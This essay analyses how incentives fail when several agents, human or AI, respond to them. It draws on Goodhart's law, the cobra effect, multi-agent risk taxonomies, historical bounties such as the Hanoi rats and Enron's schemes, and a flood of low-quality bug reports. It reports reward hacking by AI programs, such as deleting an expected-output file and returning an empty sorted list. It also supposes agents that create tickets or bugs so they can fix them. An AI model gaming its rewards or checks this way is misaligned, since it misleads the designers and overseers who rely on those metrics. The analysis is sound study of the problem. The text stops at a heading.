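# How groups of AI agents game incentives, and the harm to the whole system

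## How an incentive can fail when several agents respond to it

An incentive is a reward that one party, the designer, offers to steer what others do. The designer may be a government that pays bounties, a firm that pays bonuses, an engineer who trains AI systems by giving higher scores to the behaviour they want more of, or another AI system. The reward may be money, a score or a training signal. The goal is what the designer wants to happen. Because goals are often hard to observe, the designer chooses a metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and bases the reward on it.

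Specification gaming means meeting the stated metric while missing the goal. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an example from a catalogue of such cases in which a program that had to sort a list returned an empty one, which counted as sorted because nothing in it was out of order. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A clear example is another program in the catalogue, which deleted the file that held the expected output.

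*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model inside a software loop. The agent plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what the others do or know. Much of the theory below predates such systems and applies equally to people and firms, so "agent" here covers all of them. The sorting program went wrong with no other agents involved, but other incentives look sound until several agents respond to them.

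### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This version does not explain why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. Basketball illustrates them. Garrabrant wrote the first three examples, which Manheim reprints in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an early draft of his later paper.

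- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect metric also selects for its errors. Height helps at basketball, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who stands 6 ft 3 in.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the metric, the old relationship may no longer hold. The tallest man on record, at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces.
- Causal: pushing on one of two linked quantities need not move the other. Good players tend to be tall, but nobody grows by practising.
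- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link. Scouts who recruit on height will meet players in thick-soled shoes.

The regressional case is the simplest to write down. Suppose the metric equals the goal plus random noise, and the goal and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The best estimate of the goal is then half the metric, so a candidate who scores 4 is worth about 2. Picking high scorers still helps, but the expected gain is smaller than the difference in scores. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

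Heavy optimisation of a metric can be useless or harmful to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. If very large gaps are not too rare, the highest-scoring states can be ones where the metric is badly wrong, and optimising further can harm the goal.

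The causal variant has a plausible counterpart in language models. Engineers often train these against a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how good an answer is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model might then learn to score length, and training would produce long answers that are no better. The same paper uses "adversarial" for a single model that manipulates its own reward model, and says its models were probably not capable of that. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for cases where the adversary is a different agent from the one doing the optimising.

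### The cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant by whether the designer offers an incentive. Without one, an agent can still exploit a metric that it knows the designer will use. In their model, the metric equals the designer's goal plus another quantity, X, and the agent selects for states where its own goal multiplied by X is high. This can serve the agent even if X averages zero, when the product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all states, because the designer then keeps only states with a high metric. X tends to be high in those states, so among them a high product tends to mean a high value of the agent's goal. They name this case after Campbell's law, the warning that indicators become prone to corruption once people base decisions on them.

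Cobra effects begin with a payment. The name comes from a "supposed" episode, as Manheim and Garrabrant put it, in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and got cobra breeders. Formally, the payment changes what the agent is after:

*agent's new goal = agent's old goal + designer's metric*

The agent still has its old goal, and the metric still leaves things out. The incentive can then fail in two ways. In the normal cobra effect, the agent changes the causal structure behind the metric by finding and increasing a cause of the metric that the designer had not observed or had assumed was constant. In the non-causal form, the agent leaves that structure alone and selects hard on the metric, which worsens the regressional or extremal problem.

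A software firm might pay its support agents, human or AI, for each customer ticket they close, with the goal of solving customers' problems. In the normal form of the failure, an agent starts to open tickets itself and then close them. Every ticket had previously come from a customer, so the firm treated the supply of tickets as given, but the agent now controls it. In the non-causal form, the agent opens no tickets but picks the quickest ones, closing dozens of password resets while a customer with a lost database waits. The number of closed tickets tracked useful work when agents took whichever ticket came next, but it stops doing so when they choose tickets for speed.

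The firm can stop the first trick by checking who opened each ticket. The second involves no fake tickets, so the firm has to weight tickets by difficulty or stop letting agents choose their tickets.

Manheim's later paper states more broadly that a cobra effect occurs when the agent setting an incentive fails to anticipate either how other agents can reach the target or how the incentive will change the system. The support desk is an example of the first failure. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example illustrates the second. A regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where windmills should go, but windmills alter the wind. If the regulator pays a hundred builders to build where the wind is strongest, they can all comply without gaming the incentive and still make the model wrong together.

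### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim lists five failure modes that can occur when several agents each optimise a metric in a shared system. Incentives are only one part of his subject.

- Accidental steering: agents change the system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and a metric stops tracking its goal as a result. Fleets in different regions that overfish a common stock are his example.
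- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash, for instance by spending on the contest for a resource what they could have spent on using it.
- Adversarial optimisation: one agent exploits the gaps in another's picture of the system, as a chess engine does when it picks the opening its opponent plays worst.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent feeds another false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
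- Goal co-option: one agent gains control of the machinery that another runs on, and alters its reward, its data or its output.

Manheim treats payments as something that can "create or magnify" any of the five modes, not as a sixth. He argues the point only briefly, but it is easy to see at the support desk. The payment gets every agent working on the same number at once, and together they may change the mix of open tickets in a way that none of them planned (steering). They waste time competing for the same easy tickets (coordination failure). An agent that works out how the routing software assigns jobs can exploit it to get better ones (adversarial optimisation). Another can file fake tickets (spoofing), and one with access to the counter can edit it (co-option). All of these were possible before the firm offered the money, but the money gave every agent a motive.

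He also explains why designers keep missing such failures. Any model of a complex system is simpler than the system, so control based on it will be imperfect. Control gets much worse when there are other agents, because what each should do depends on what it expects the rest to do. In poker, his example, adding a third player to a two-player game multiplies the possible deals roughly a thousandfold, and once betting starts, each player must also work out what the others have inferred from the bets so far. Designers commonly cope with this complexity by treating other agents as noise or assuming that none of them is hostile.

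Manheim concludes that these failures are fundamental to interaction between complex agents and will worsen as the agents improve. But the complexity argument shows only that any model of other agents will contain some error, not how much harm that error will do. Manheim described the failures known by 2018 as minimally disruptive. He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who treats specification gaming as errors in specifying the objective, which a designer could in principle correct.

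Manheim acknowledges several limits to his list. Most of his examples involve two parties, or several agents that are each benign, so the list largely omits indirect manipulation and coordinated manipulation by a group. It also leaves out other factors that compound a metric failure, such as when a crime-prediction system sends more police to an area, they find more crime there, and the new figures confirm the prediction. Finally, it excludes failures that do not come from over-optimising a metric, such as bias absorbed from training data. With those caveats, he calls the list "conceptually complete". In the draft, he had doubted both that the five modes covered everything and that they did not overlap. The doubt about overlap still looks fair, because the fake tickets above are an instance of both spoofing and the normal cobra effect.

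### Equilibrium and externality

Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of API credits, which are prepaid calls to an outside software service. Each agent does better by using credits whenever they help its own task, but together the agents exhaust the pool well before it refills, and everyone's work stalls.

Reduce the team to two agents, A and B, and reward each for the tasks it finishes that day. The numbers here are invented.

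| | B uses credits sparingly | B uses credits freely |
|---|---|---|
| A uses credits sparingly | A finishes 6, B finishes 6 | A finishes 2, B finishes 8 |
| A uses credits freely | A finishes 8, B finishes 2 | A finishes 3, B finishes 3 |

If B is sparing, A finishes 6 tasks by being sparing and 8 by using credits freely. If B uses credits freely, A finishes 2 tasks by being sparing and 3 by using them freely. Free use is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both use credits freely and finish 3 tasks each. This is a Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Here, an agent that switched to being sparing while the other did not would finish 2 tasks instead of 3.

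The organisation gets 6 tasks a day instead of a possible 12 because of an externality, an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent's own reward does not include. When A switches to free use while B is still sparing, A gains 2 tasks and B loses 4, but A's reward includes only the gain.

The table describes one day of interaction between agents that pursue their reward competently. Agents that meet every day can respond to each other's past restraint or greed, which makes other outcomes possible. An agent that reasons badly may not reach the equilibrium.

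### Where recent taxonomies place the problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that want the same thing. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain. It covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. The equilibrium in the table is a conflict in this sense because both agents would prefer 6 tasks to 3. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers who should compete keep prices high together.

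Miscoordination, unlike conflict and collusion, can happen without bad incentives. Hammond and colleagues ran a simulation with two driving agents built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, following American convention, and the other by pulling to the left, following Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Both agents had the goal of letting the ambulance through. The failure occurred without any change to their rewards, and changing the rewards would not obviously fix it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because they arise from the agents' goals.

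The survey also names seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures, including private information, selection pressures and feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another. It excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the closest to their own and find his focus on over-optimisation helpful, but say it does not neatly capture every factor.

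In an August 2026 report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort failures in agents' interactions into four categories: miscoordination; propagation and contagion, where an error or malicious instruction travels from agent to agent; strategic and incentive failures; and infrastructure and environment failures, where the combined effect of many agents disrupts the market or other system they share. In an incentive failure, each agent pursues its own task as specified, but the collective result gets worse.

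Reid and colleagues also group the risks by who governs the agents: one organisation, several under common rules, or nobody. They introduce incentive failures only at the second level, where agents act for principals with divergent interests. But these failures seem to belong at the first level too, since the credit pool, their first example of a shared resource, belongs to a single organisation, and separate rewards were enough to cause the trouble. For now, though, such failures may have limited opportunities to arise inside firms. Reid and colleagues gathered from talks with a selection of companies in mid-2026 that many had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools that delegate work to sub-agents.

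### A fault in one reward, or a fault between agents

Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent's behaviour makes its own outcome worse because of what other agents do. The two agents in the table meet this definition, since each finishes 3 tasks instead of 6, but sellers who collude successfully do not, because they profit at their customers' expense. When judging incentives, it makes more sense to ask whether the agents' behaviour harms the designer's goal or the wider system, regardless of who benefits.

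A rough way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to keep the reward unchanged and see whether the failure persists when one agent works alone. The sorting program still returns its empty list, and the support agent that opens its own tickets is still rewarded for closing them. The support agent's case is a cobra effect, which is classed as a multi-agent failure even though it needs only a designer and one other agent. In both cases the metric mismeasures the agent's work, so the natural fix is a better metric.

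With the credit pool, by contrast, a single agent bears all the consequences of running out, so a competent one will pace its use. The waste appears when a second agent is added under the same reward, even though the metric is accurate for both and counts only completed tasks. An engineer who tested each agent separately would find nothing to fix. Reid and colleagues make the general point that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents", and conclude that governance has to address the system of interacting agents.

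Real cases often mix the two, since one agent's gaming can spread to other agents or get worse around them. Making each agent loyal to its own user does not remove the second kind of fault either. If A and B were perfectly loyal to different users, each of whom wanted as many tasks finished as possible, they would still drain the pool.

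## What bounties, carbon credits and electricity markets show

Governments offered rewards to large groups of self-interested strangers long before AI agents existed. Five of these schemes are often cited as warnings about incentives that backfired. The evidence for them ranges from a newspaper rumour to a guilty plea, and it is weakest for the most famous scheme.

### Cobras in British India

The German economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. In his anecdote, the British authorities in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the authorities found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and Delhi had more cobras than before the bounty.

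In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, reports that it looked for the origin of the story and found no contemporary account of a breeding operation and no prosecution for one. The bounties were real. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in southern India, began paying two annas (threepence) for each venomous snake. Claims rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and the government spent £15,728 over the year. In May 1873 it halved the payment and limited it to cobras.

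That September a newspaper repeated an allegation that some people in Madras bred cobras for the reward. The writer doubted it because the province had so much snake-filled scrub that nobody needed to breed them. The jump in claims could have come from breeding, but it could just as easily have come from more people learning of the reward in a province full of wild snakes. A doctor who supervised the rewards in Bangalore estimated that there were about 1,000 cobras per square mile locally.

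In 1887 the Bombay government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. Its secretary, H. M. Phipson, called this "highly improbable" and wrote that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour came from villagers who picked up snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and worth money. He wanted the government to encourage this egg collecting, presumably because it still removed snakes. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, argued that breeding could never pay because venomous snakes take so long to grow. But Phipson's egg collectors evidently expected to be paid for hatchlings, which weakens Fayrer's argument.

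The Friends of Snakes Society has a stake in the matter, since it campaigns for snakes and wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect" because the story caricatures Indians as cunning. The lack of prosecutions is also only modest evidence, since a villager with a few snakes would have had good reason to keep quiet. But none of the documents the society quotes mentions the mass release or the rise in wild cobras with which the anecdote ends. The allegations it traced also concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi.

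The rumour did affect policy. In 1877 the Bombay government considered raising its snake rewards but decided against it, arguing that higher payments would put "a premium on breeding them". It cited no case of breeding. At about this time, Fayrer estimated that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India. If larger rewards would have prevented some of these deaths, the fear of a cobra effect did harm by keeping the rewards low.

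### Rats in Hanoi

The story of the Hanoi rats resembles Siebert's and is documented in archives. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague from southern China, and the city's new sewers were an excellent place for rats to live. The Vietnamese sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt them. The city then offered a bounty of about a cent per rat. Officials asked only for the tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, the historian Michael Vann explained in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018).

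Officials designed the bounty to clear Hanoi's sewers, but it also attracted rat farmers and smugglers, whom they had not had in mind. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that people cut off the rats' tails, which rats can live without, and let them go to breed. Within about three months, officials had noticed tailless rats outside the city and found rat farms in suburban villages. They also uncovered a trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin, or northern Vietnam.

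Vann first learned of the episode from a dossier of about a hundred daily kill sheets in the French colonial archives. The sheets record a few hundred rats killed a day in April 1902, more than 20,000 on one later day, and none by the time they end in July. The dossier didn't explain the rise or the fall. Vann reconstructed the rest over two decades from memoirs, medical records and other archives, and his account of the farms relies on what colonial officials found and wrote down.

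That is good evidence that the gaming happened, but much weaker evidence of its scale, because nobody can say what share of the tails came from farms. The sheets record only what claimants handed in, which they had a reason to inflate, so we can't tell from them whether Hanoi ended up with more rats or fewer. Vann says the French came to rely on harsher measures against plague, such as quarantining the sick and burning their belongings, which worked better but angered the population.

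### Wild pigs at Fort Benning

Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, began paying a bounty on wild pigs in June 2007. The base hoped to eradicate the pigs, which were eating protected tortoises and getting in the way of training. An officer told Fox News that the base had priced civilian contractors and found them far too expensive. It paid its own licensed hunters $25 a tail, then $40 from January 2008 after they complained about the price of fuel. It also lent them traps and gave them bait.

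Researchers were already counting the base's pigs with cameras for another project when the bounty started. In *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017) used those surveys to track pig numbers in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each, from July 2007 to February 2008. The bounty covered both areas, but the base banned baiting, trapping and night hunting in the northern one.

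| | South (bait allowed) | North (no bait) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs per km², first survey | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Pigs per km², last survey | 3.52 | 1.95 |
| Young per adult female, first survey | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Young per adult female, last survey | 3.38 | 2.91 |
| Pigs killed for the bounty | 78 | 12 |

Across the base, hunters turned in 1,138 tails, and the programme cost $57,296, or about $50 a pig. Hunters had already been killing an average of 939 pigs a year without payment, so the base may have paid mostly for pigs they would have shot anyway.

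Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest two ways in which the programme itself went wrong. Participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of canteen slops around the base as bait, and well-fed pigs have more young. Hunters also seem to have preferred trophies, and because the bounty was the same for every tail, they lost no money by choosing them. Of the pigs killed in the southern area, 45% were adult males. Killing males hardly slows population growth, because one male can mate with many females.

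Both explanations are hypotheses, and the figures from the north are a reason not to put too much weight on bait. The number of young per female almost tripled there too, although hunters put out no bait. Ditchkoff and colleagues point out that a severe drought was easing and that the acorn crop that autumn was well above average. The southern area also had more hardwood forest than the north, and its pig population started well below the previous year's level, so it had room to recover. Because the bounty covered the entire base, there was no area without a bounty for comparison. The study shows fairly convincingly that the bounty did not reduce pig numbers in these two areas, but it does not show that the bounty caused the increase.

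Reports also circulated that people bought pigs' tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army. Ditchkoff and colleagues do not examine these reports, although they mention that fraud was a common problem in earlier bounties. Buying tails would have wasted the base's money and inflated the count of kills, but it could not have increased the number of pigs in the forest.

### Waste gas at Russian chemical plants

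Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a project that cut greenhouse gas emissions could earn carbon credits. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and a buyer could use it to cover a tonne of its own emissions. Destroying two industrial waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6, was unusually lucrative. Factories produce HFC-23 as waste when they make a refrigerant called HCFC-22, and some SF6 goes to waste when they make it for electrical equipment. Under the treaty, a tonne of SF6 counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €20 a credit, destroying a tonne could earn €478,000, far more than the destruction cost.

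A plant that earns carbon credits for destroying waste gas can earn more by producing more of it. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined the Russian projects that did this under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto scheme for projects in developed countries. All of them increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. At one plant, HaloPolymer Perm, waste SF6 was 2% of useful SF6 before the plant could earn credits. It reached 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

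The ratio of waste to sales is better evidence than total waste, because a plant that sold more SF6 would also have produced more waste, but its waste per tonne sold should have stayed about the same. Instead, waste per tonne sold rose more than eightfold, with no matching increase in useful output. The data cover only a few plants, with no comparison group, and the companies did not respond to a reporter's request for comment. Even so, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a factory to start producing so much more waste per tonne just as waste became valuable.

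The climate was harmed when buyers of the credits emitted carbon dioxide that the credits were supposed to offset. The extra gas did no direct harm if the plants destroyed it as they claimed. Schneider estimated an excess of 28 to 33 million credits. These would have been worth more than half a billion euros at the 2008 price, though the price later fell below €1 per credit. He called the weak supervision a loophole in the treaty. International oversight was optional for the host country, and only 3% of Joint Implementation credits had come from projects that received it.

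The larger Clean Development Mechanism did the same job for projects in developing countries, and its rules capped the amount of HFC-23 that a plant could claim for. Schneider had already reported in a 2011 article in *Climate Policy* that some plants in that scheme nevertheless generated less waste gas in periods when they could not earn credits for it, and more when they could. The Stanford law researcher Michael Wara told Scientific American that the Russian results were "not at all surprising".

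### Congestion payments in California

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. Power lines between regions of the state had limited capacity, so traders told the grid operator in advance where they planned to send power. If the plans exceeded a line's capacity, the operator charged those using the line and paid traders who changed their plans in a way that eased the load. The operator was paying for changes in what traders said they intended to do.

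In memos written in December 2000, lawyers advising the energy trading company Enron described how its traders exploited this. In a scheme called Load Shift, the traders overstated how much power they would need in one region and understated it in another. This made the power line between the regions look congested, and the traders could then earn money by correcting their own schedules.

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts and real demand will use 950. A trader schedules another 150 megawatts that it has no intention of sending, which brings the total to 1,100. The operator offers traders $50 for each megawatt they withdraw, so the trader withdraws 100 of its fictitious megawatts and collects $5,000. The line then carries 950 megawatts, as it would have without the trader.

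In another scheme, Death Star, Enron scheduled power in a circle. It scheduled power against the direction of the congestion and got paid for easing it, then scheduled the same power back to where it started over lines the operator could not see. The lawyers noted that Enron earned these payments without moving any energy or relieving any congestion.

The official findings make this the best documented of the five cases. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published the memos in 2002. That October, Timothy Belden, who had run Enron's West Coast trading desk, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The FERC staff's *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) found significant manipulation by Enron and others, but did not blame it for the whole crisis of 2000–01, when prices soared and parts of the state lost power. The report traced the crisis to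 a supply shortage and a badly flawed market design that also made the manipulation possible.

### What the schemes have in common

In each scheme, claimants could hand over what the scheme paid for without providing what the designer wanted. Each scheme also relied on a baseline, an assumption about what would have happened without the payment. The carbon scheme stated its baseline, while the bounties left theirs unstated. Paying for every tail increases the number of animals killed only if nobody would have killed those animals without payment.

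| Scheme | What earned the payment | Did claimants create more of it? | Who could claim | Assumed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian snakes | A dead snake | Alleged, never documented | Anyone | No snakes killed |
| Hanoi rats | A tail | Yes, by farming and smuggling | Anyone | No rats killed |
| Fort Benning pigs | A tail | Not on purpose, though bait may have helped | About 2,600 licensed hunters | No pigs killed |
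| Russian waste gas | Gas destroyed | Yes | A few plants | The plant would have made and released that much gas |
| California congestion | A changed schedule | Yes | Registered traders | The trader's earlier schedule was honest |

Whether a scheme is open to everyone seems to matter less than the popular stories suggest. Open entry let rat farmers outside Hanoi collect money meant for clearing the sewers, but the cases with the firmest evidence of deliberate gaming, in Russia and California, involved a small number of known companies. Open entry makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, but restricting entry does not help if the remaining participants can find it too.

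Control of the baseline looks more dangerous. The Russian plants and the Californian traders set the level from which the designer measured their improvement, so they could get worse first and then be paid for getting better. Checking the token would not have caught them. An inspector in Hanoi could at least have asked to see the whole rat instead of just its tail, but an inspector at Perm would have seen real SF6 being incinerated.

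The hunters at Fort Benning may all have been honest, and each tail may have come from a pig shot on the base. Even so, the number of tails was a poor guide to how many pigs were left, because it didn't reflect which pigs died or how fast the others were breeding.

### Are failures just easier to remember?

These five schemes are well known because they went wrong, and people rarely write about bounties that worked. The five cases can therefore show at most how incentives fail, not how often.

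Ditchkoff and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that pest bounty programmes have usually not achieved a significant or cost-effective reduction in the target species. Many failed because the payment was too low for people to bother, or because it was high enough to be worth the risk and some of them cheated. In 1874 Bengal offered too little. It paid two annas for each live cobra, about a day's ordinary wage, and hunters in one district had to carry the snake for several hours to a government station. Most divisions reported no cobras at all.

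Other incentives have worked well, including the US market in sulphur dioxide, which resembles the carbon scheme on the surface. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants causes acid rain. A 1990 law capped the plants' total emissions and divided the cap into allowances of one ton each. A plant that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances, and a plant that emitted more than it held allowances for had to pay a heavy fine. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, economists who reviewed the programme in 2013, report that power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%.

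Trading was only partly responsible for this. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport, so some plants would have switched to it anyway. But plants had to continuously monitor the gas leaving their chimneys, so the programme measured something close to the actual harm. They would also have earned nothing from the Russian trick of making more pollution in order to clean it up, because the law had fixed the number of allowances in advance. It based each plant's share mainly on the fuel it had burned in 1985–87, which the plant could no longer change.

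The programme did go wrong in one part, where participants had a say in the baseline. In the first phase, which started with the dirtiest plants, owners could volunteer additional generating units and receive allowances based on those units' past emissions. Juan-Pablo Montero, an economist who studied these volunteers in 1999, found that owners tended to enter units whose emissions had already fallen below their historical level. By choosing these units, they received allowances for reductions that had happened without the programme, and they did not have to falsify anything.

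### What carries over to AI agents

The payment flaws in the table do not depend on the claimant being human. A support agent that opens tickets just to close them, like the one in the previous section, is doing what Enron's traders did with their schedules. A coding agent rewarded for each bug it fixes could likewise introduce bugs and then fix them. An agent rewarded for improving on a baseline it can influence has the same opportunity as the plant in Perm, though it may not take it.

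Software works faster and costs less than breeding animals, which mostly helps the agent gaming a reward. Fayrer thought that breeding snakes for the bounty could not pay, because snakes grow slowly and Bengal's villagers had better ways to earn two annas. Software doesn't have these limits, and an agent can produce a thousand tickets far faster than a farmer can raise rats. The French took about three months to discover what was happening in Hanoi, and a payment to fast software could do a great deal of damage in that time. Software also helps the designer, because an engineer can log everything an agent does and run it again with the reward switched off. Schneider had to wait for gaps in the crediting periods to compare behaviour with and without the reward.

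Limiting who may claim a reward gives less protection when the claimants are AI agents, because they are easy to copy. Of the roughly 2,600 people licensed to hunt at Fort Benning, only 29 took bounty pigs in the southern study area, because most people have jobs and other hobbies. An operator who admits one AI agent may in effect admit thousands of copies. If one copy games a reward, the rest probably will too when they face the same situation. This similarity also makes AI agents easier to study in advance than hunters, because a test on one copy is a good guide to how the others will behave, at least as long as they have the same instructions and information.

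Legal liability works poorly on AI agents, and it had limits even with people. Lawyers explained the risks to Enron's traders, and the guilty pleas came only after the crisis was over. The Russian plants seem to have exploited a gap in the rules, so there may have been nothing to prosecute. A fine or prison sentence doesn't deter an AI agent unless someone builds a penalty into its training or reward. The company that deployed the agent can still be held liable, and that may be enough where the company can see what its agents are doing and has money to lose.

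Reputation has a similar weakness. In 2003 FERC revoked Enron's right to sell power at market prices. The penalty mattered because Enron could not quickly return under another name. An AI agent with a disposable account can, unless the market operator ties each account to a person or firm responsible for it.

Motives are the least certain part of the comparison. People in Hanoi could tell from the terms of the bounty what a tail was worth. An AI agent may never discover a loophole unless it comes across it in training or infers it from a description of how its work is scored. People also had other motives, such as the hunters' preference for large males and the sewer workers' disgust, and these sometimes affected the outcome more than the bounty did. An agent will not share the workers' disgust, but it may have acquired other preferences in training, and its designer will know less about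 them than the Army knew about hunters.

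## Rewards claimed by agents the designer did not have in mind

A designer usually sets a reward with particular claimants in mind, such as hunters with a free weekend or programmers who enjoy finding bugs. The easiest way for these people to earn the reward is to do the job. But a new kind of agent may be able to make valid-looking claims without producing the intended result, at a cost below the reward. If anyone may claim, these agents enter and the number of claims rises. A designer who judges the scheme by its claims will mistake the rise for success and may add money, which attracts more such claims.

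The rat farmers in Hanoi's suburbs claimed rewards from a scheme whose designers did not have them in mind, whereas the chemical plants that made extra HFC-23 were part of their scheme from the start. AI agents can also join schemes that were not designed for them, by submitting bug reports, code fixes or hours of software use that only look like work.

### A bounty with a breeder in it

Suppose a town pays 10 for each dead pest, from a budget of 10,000. Five catchers can each remove 100 pests, at costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per pest, and any further pest would cost more than 10 to catch. All five catchers make a profit, so the town gets 500 removals for 5,000.

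Then a breeder arrives who can raise and kill pests for 6 each. The breeder makes 4 on every claim and keeps claiming until the money runs out. If the catchers still bring in their 500, the breeder brings in another 500. The town has now bought 1,000 dead pests at the usual price, but only 500 came from the wild, so each wild pest removed has cost the town 20. In the town's records, the scheme appears to have doubled its output. The breeder also spent 3,000 on raising animals that nobody needed.

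Removals stay at 500 only if the breeder doesn't crowd out the catchers. The two catchers with costs of 7 and 9 would earn more by breeding at a cost of 6, and if they switch, removals fall to 300. If the breeder hands in 1,000 animals before the catchers start, the town spends its whole budget and removes nothing.

| | Claims paid | Pests removed | Spending | Cost per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
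| Catchers only | 500 | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Breeder joins, catchers carry on | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Two catchers switch to breeding | 1,000 | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Breeder claims everything first | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | – |

The town may do further damage when it discovers the breeding and ends the bounty. The breeder then has a reason to release the animals, which are worth nothing and cost money to feed. If the catchers removed 500 pests and the breeder releases 600, the town has paid 10,000 for 100 extra pests, even before the released ones breed. If crowding out limits removals to 300, releasing 301 is enough to leave the town with more pests than it started with.

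The town could try cutting the bounty to 5.50. Breeding would no longer be profitable, and the three catchers with the lowest costs would still remove 300 pests for 1,650. That is a decent bargain, but only because those catchers have lower costs than the breeder. If breeding cost 0.50, any bounty low enough to stop it would also drive out every catcher. Designers often face this problem with AI agents, because a language model can write a report in minutes that a person would need a day to research.

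### The flood of bug reports at curl

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. One of the best-documented floods of machine-written claims hit the bounty run by curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, reviewed the bounty's record on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, when he closed it at the end of January 2026. Since April 2019 the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). The share of reports that turned out to be real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed "AI slop", or careless machine-written text, and people who misrepresented whatever they found as a critical flaw.

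Because curl paid only for confirmed flaws, it did not lose money as the town did, but invalid reports used up its maintainers' limited time. At a 15% success rate, they had to check six or seven reports for each real vulnerability, and at 5%, twenty. Stenberg told Computer Weekly, in *Vulnerability reports*, that the number of reports had doubled from 2024 to 2025 and that each one now took longer to judge. When he asked people who had submitted reports a question, some passed it to an AI and pasted back the answer.

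These figures suggest that the number of real reports fell while the total rose. In 2024, about 15 of every 100 reports were real. In 2025, the number of reports doubled, and fewer than 10 of every 200 were real. This doesn't prove that slop crowded out good researchers. Stenberg suggests that they may already have found the easy flaws.

Poor odds did not discourage the senders because the average payment was about $1,150, so even a one-in-twenty chance was worth more than $50. Slop presumably did worse than the average report, but someone who can produce a report in minutes doesn't need good odds. In his mailing-list letter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in sixteen hours during the second week of January. Some described genuine bugs, but none was a vulnerability.

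### Was it the money?

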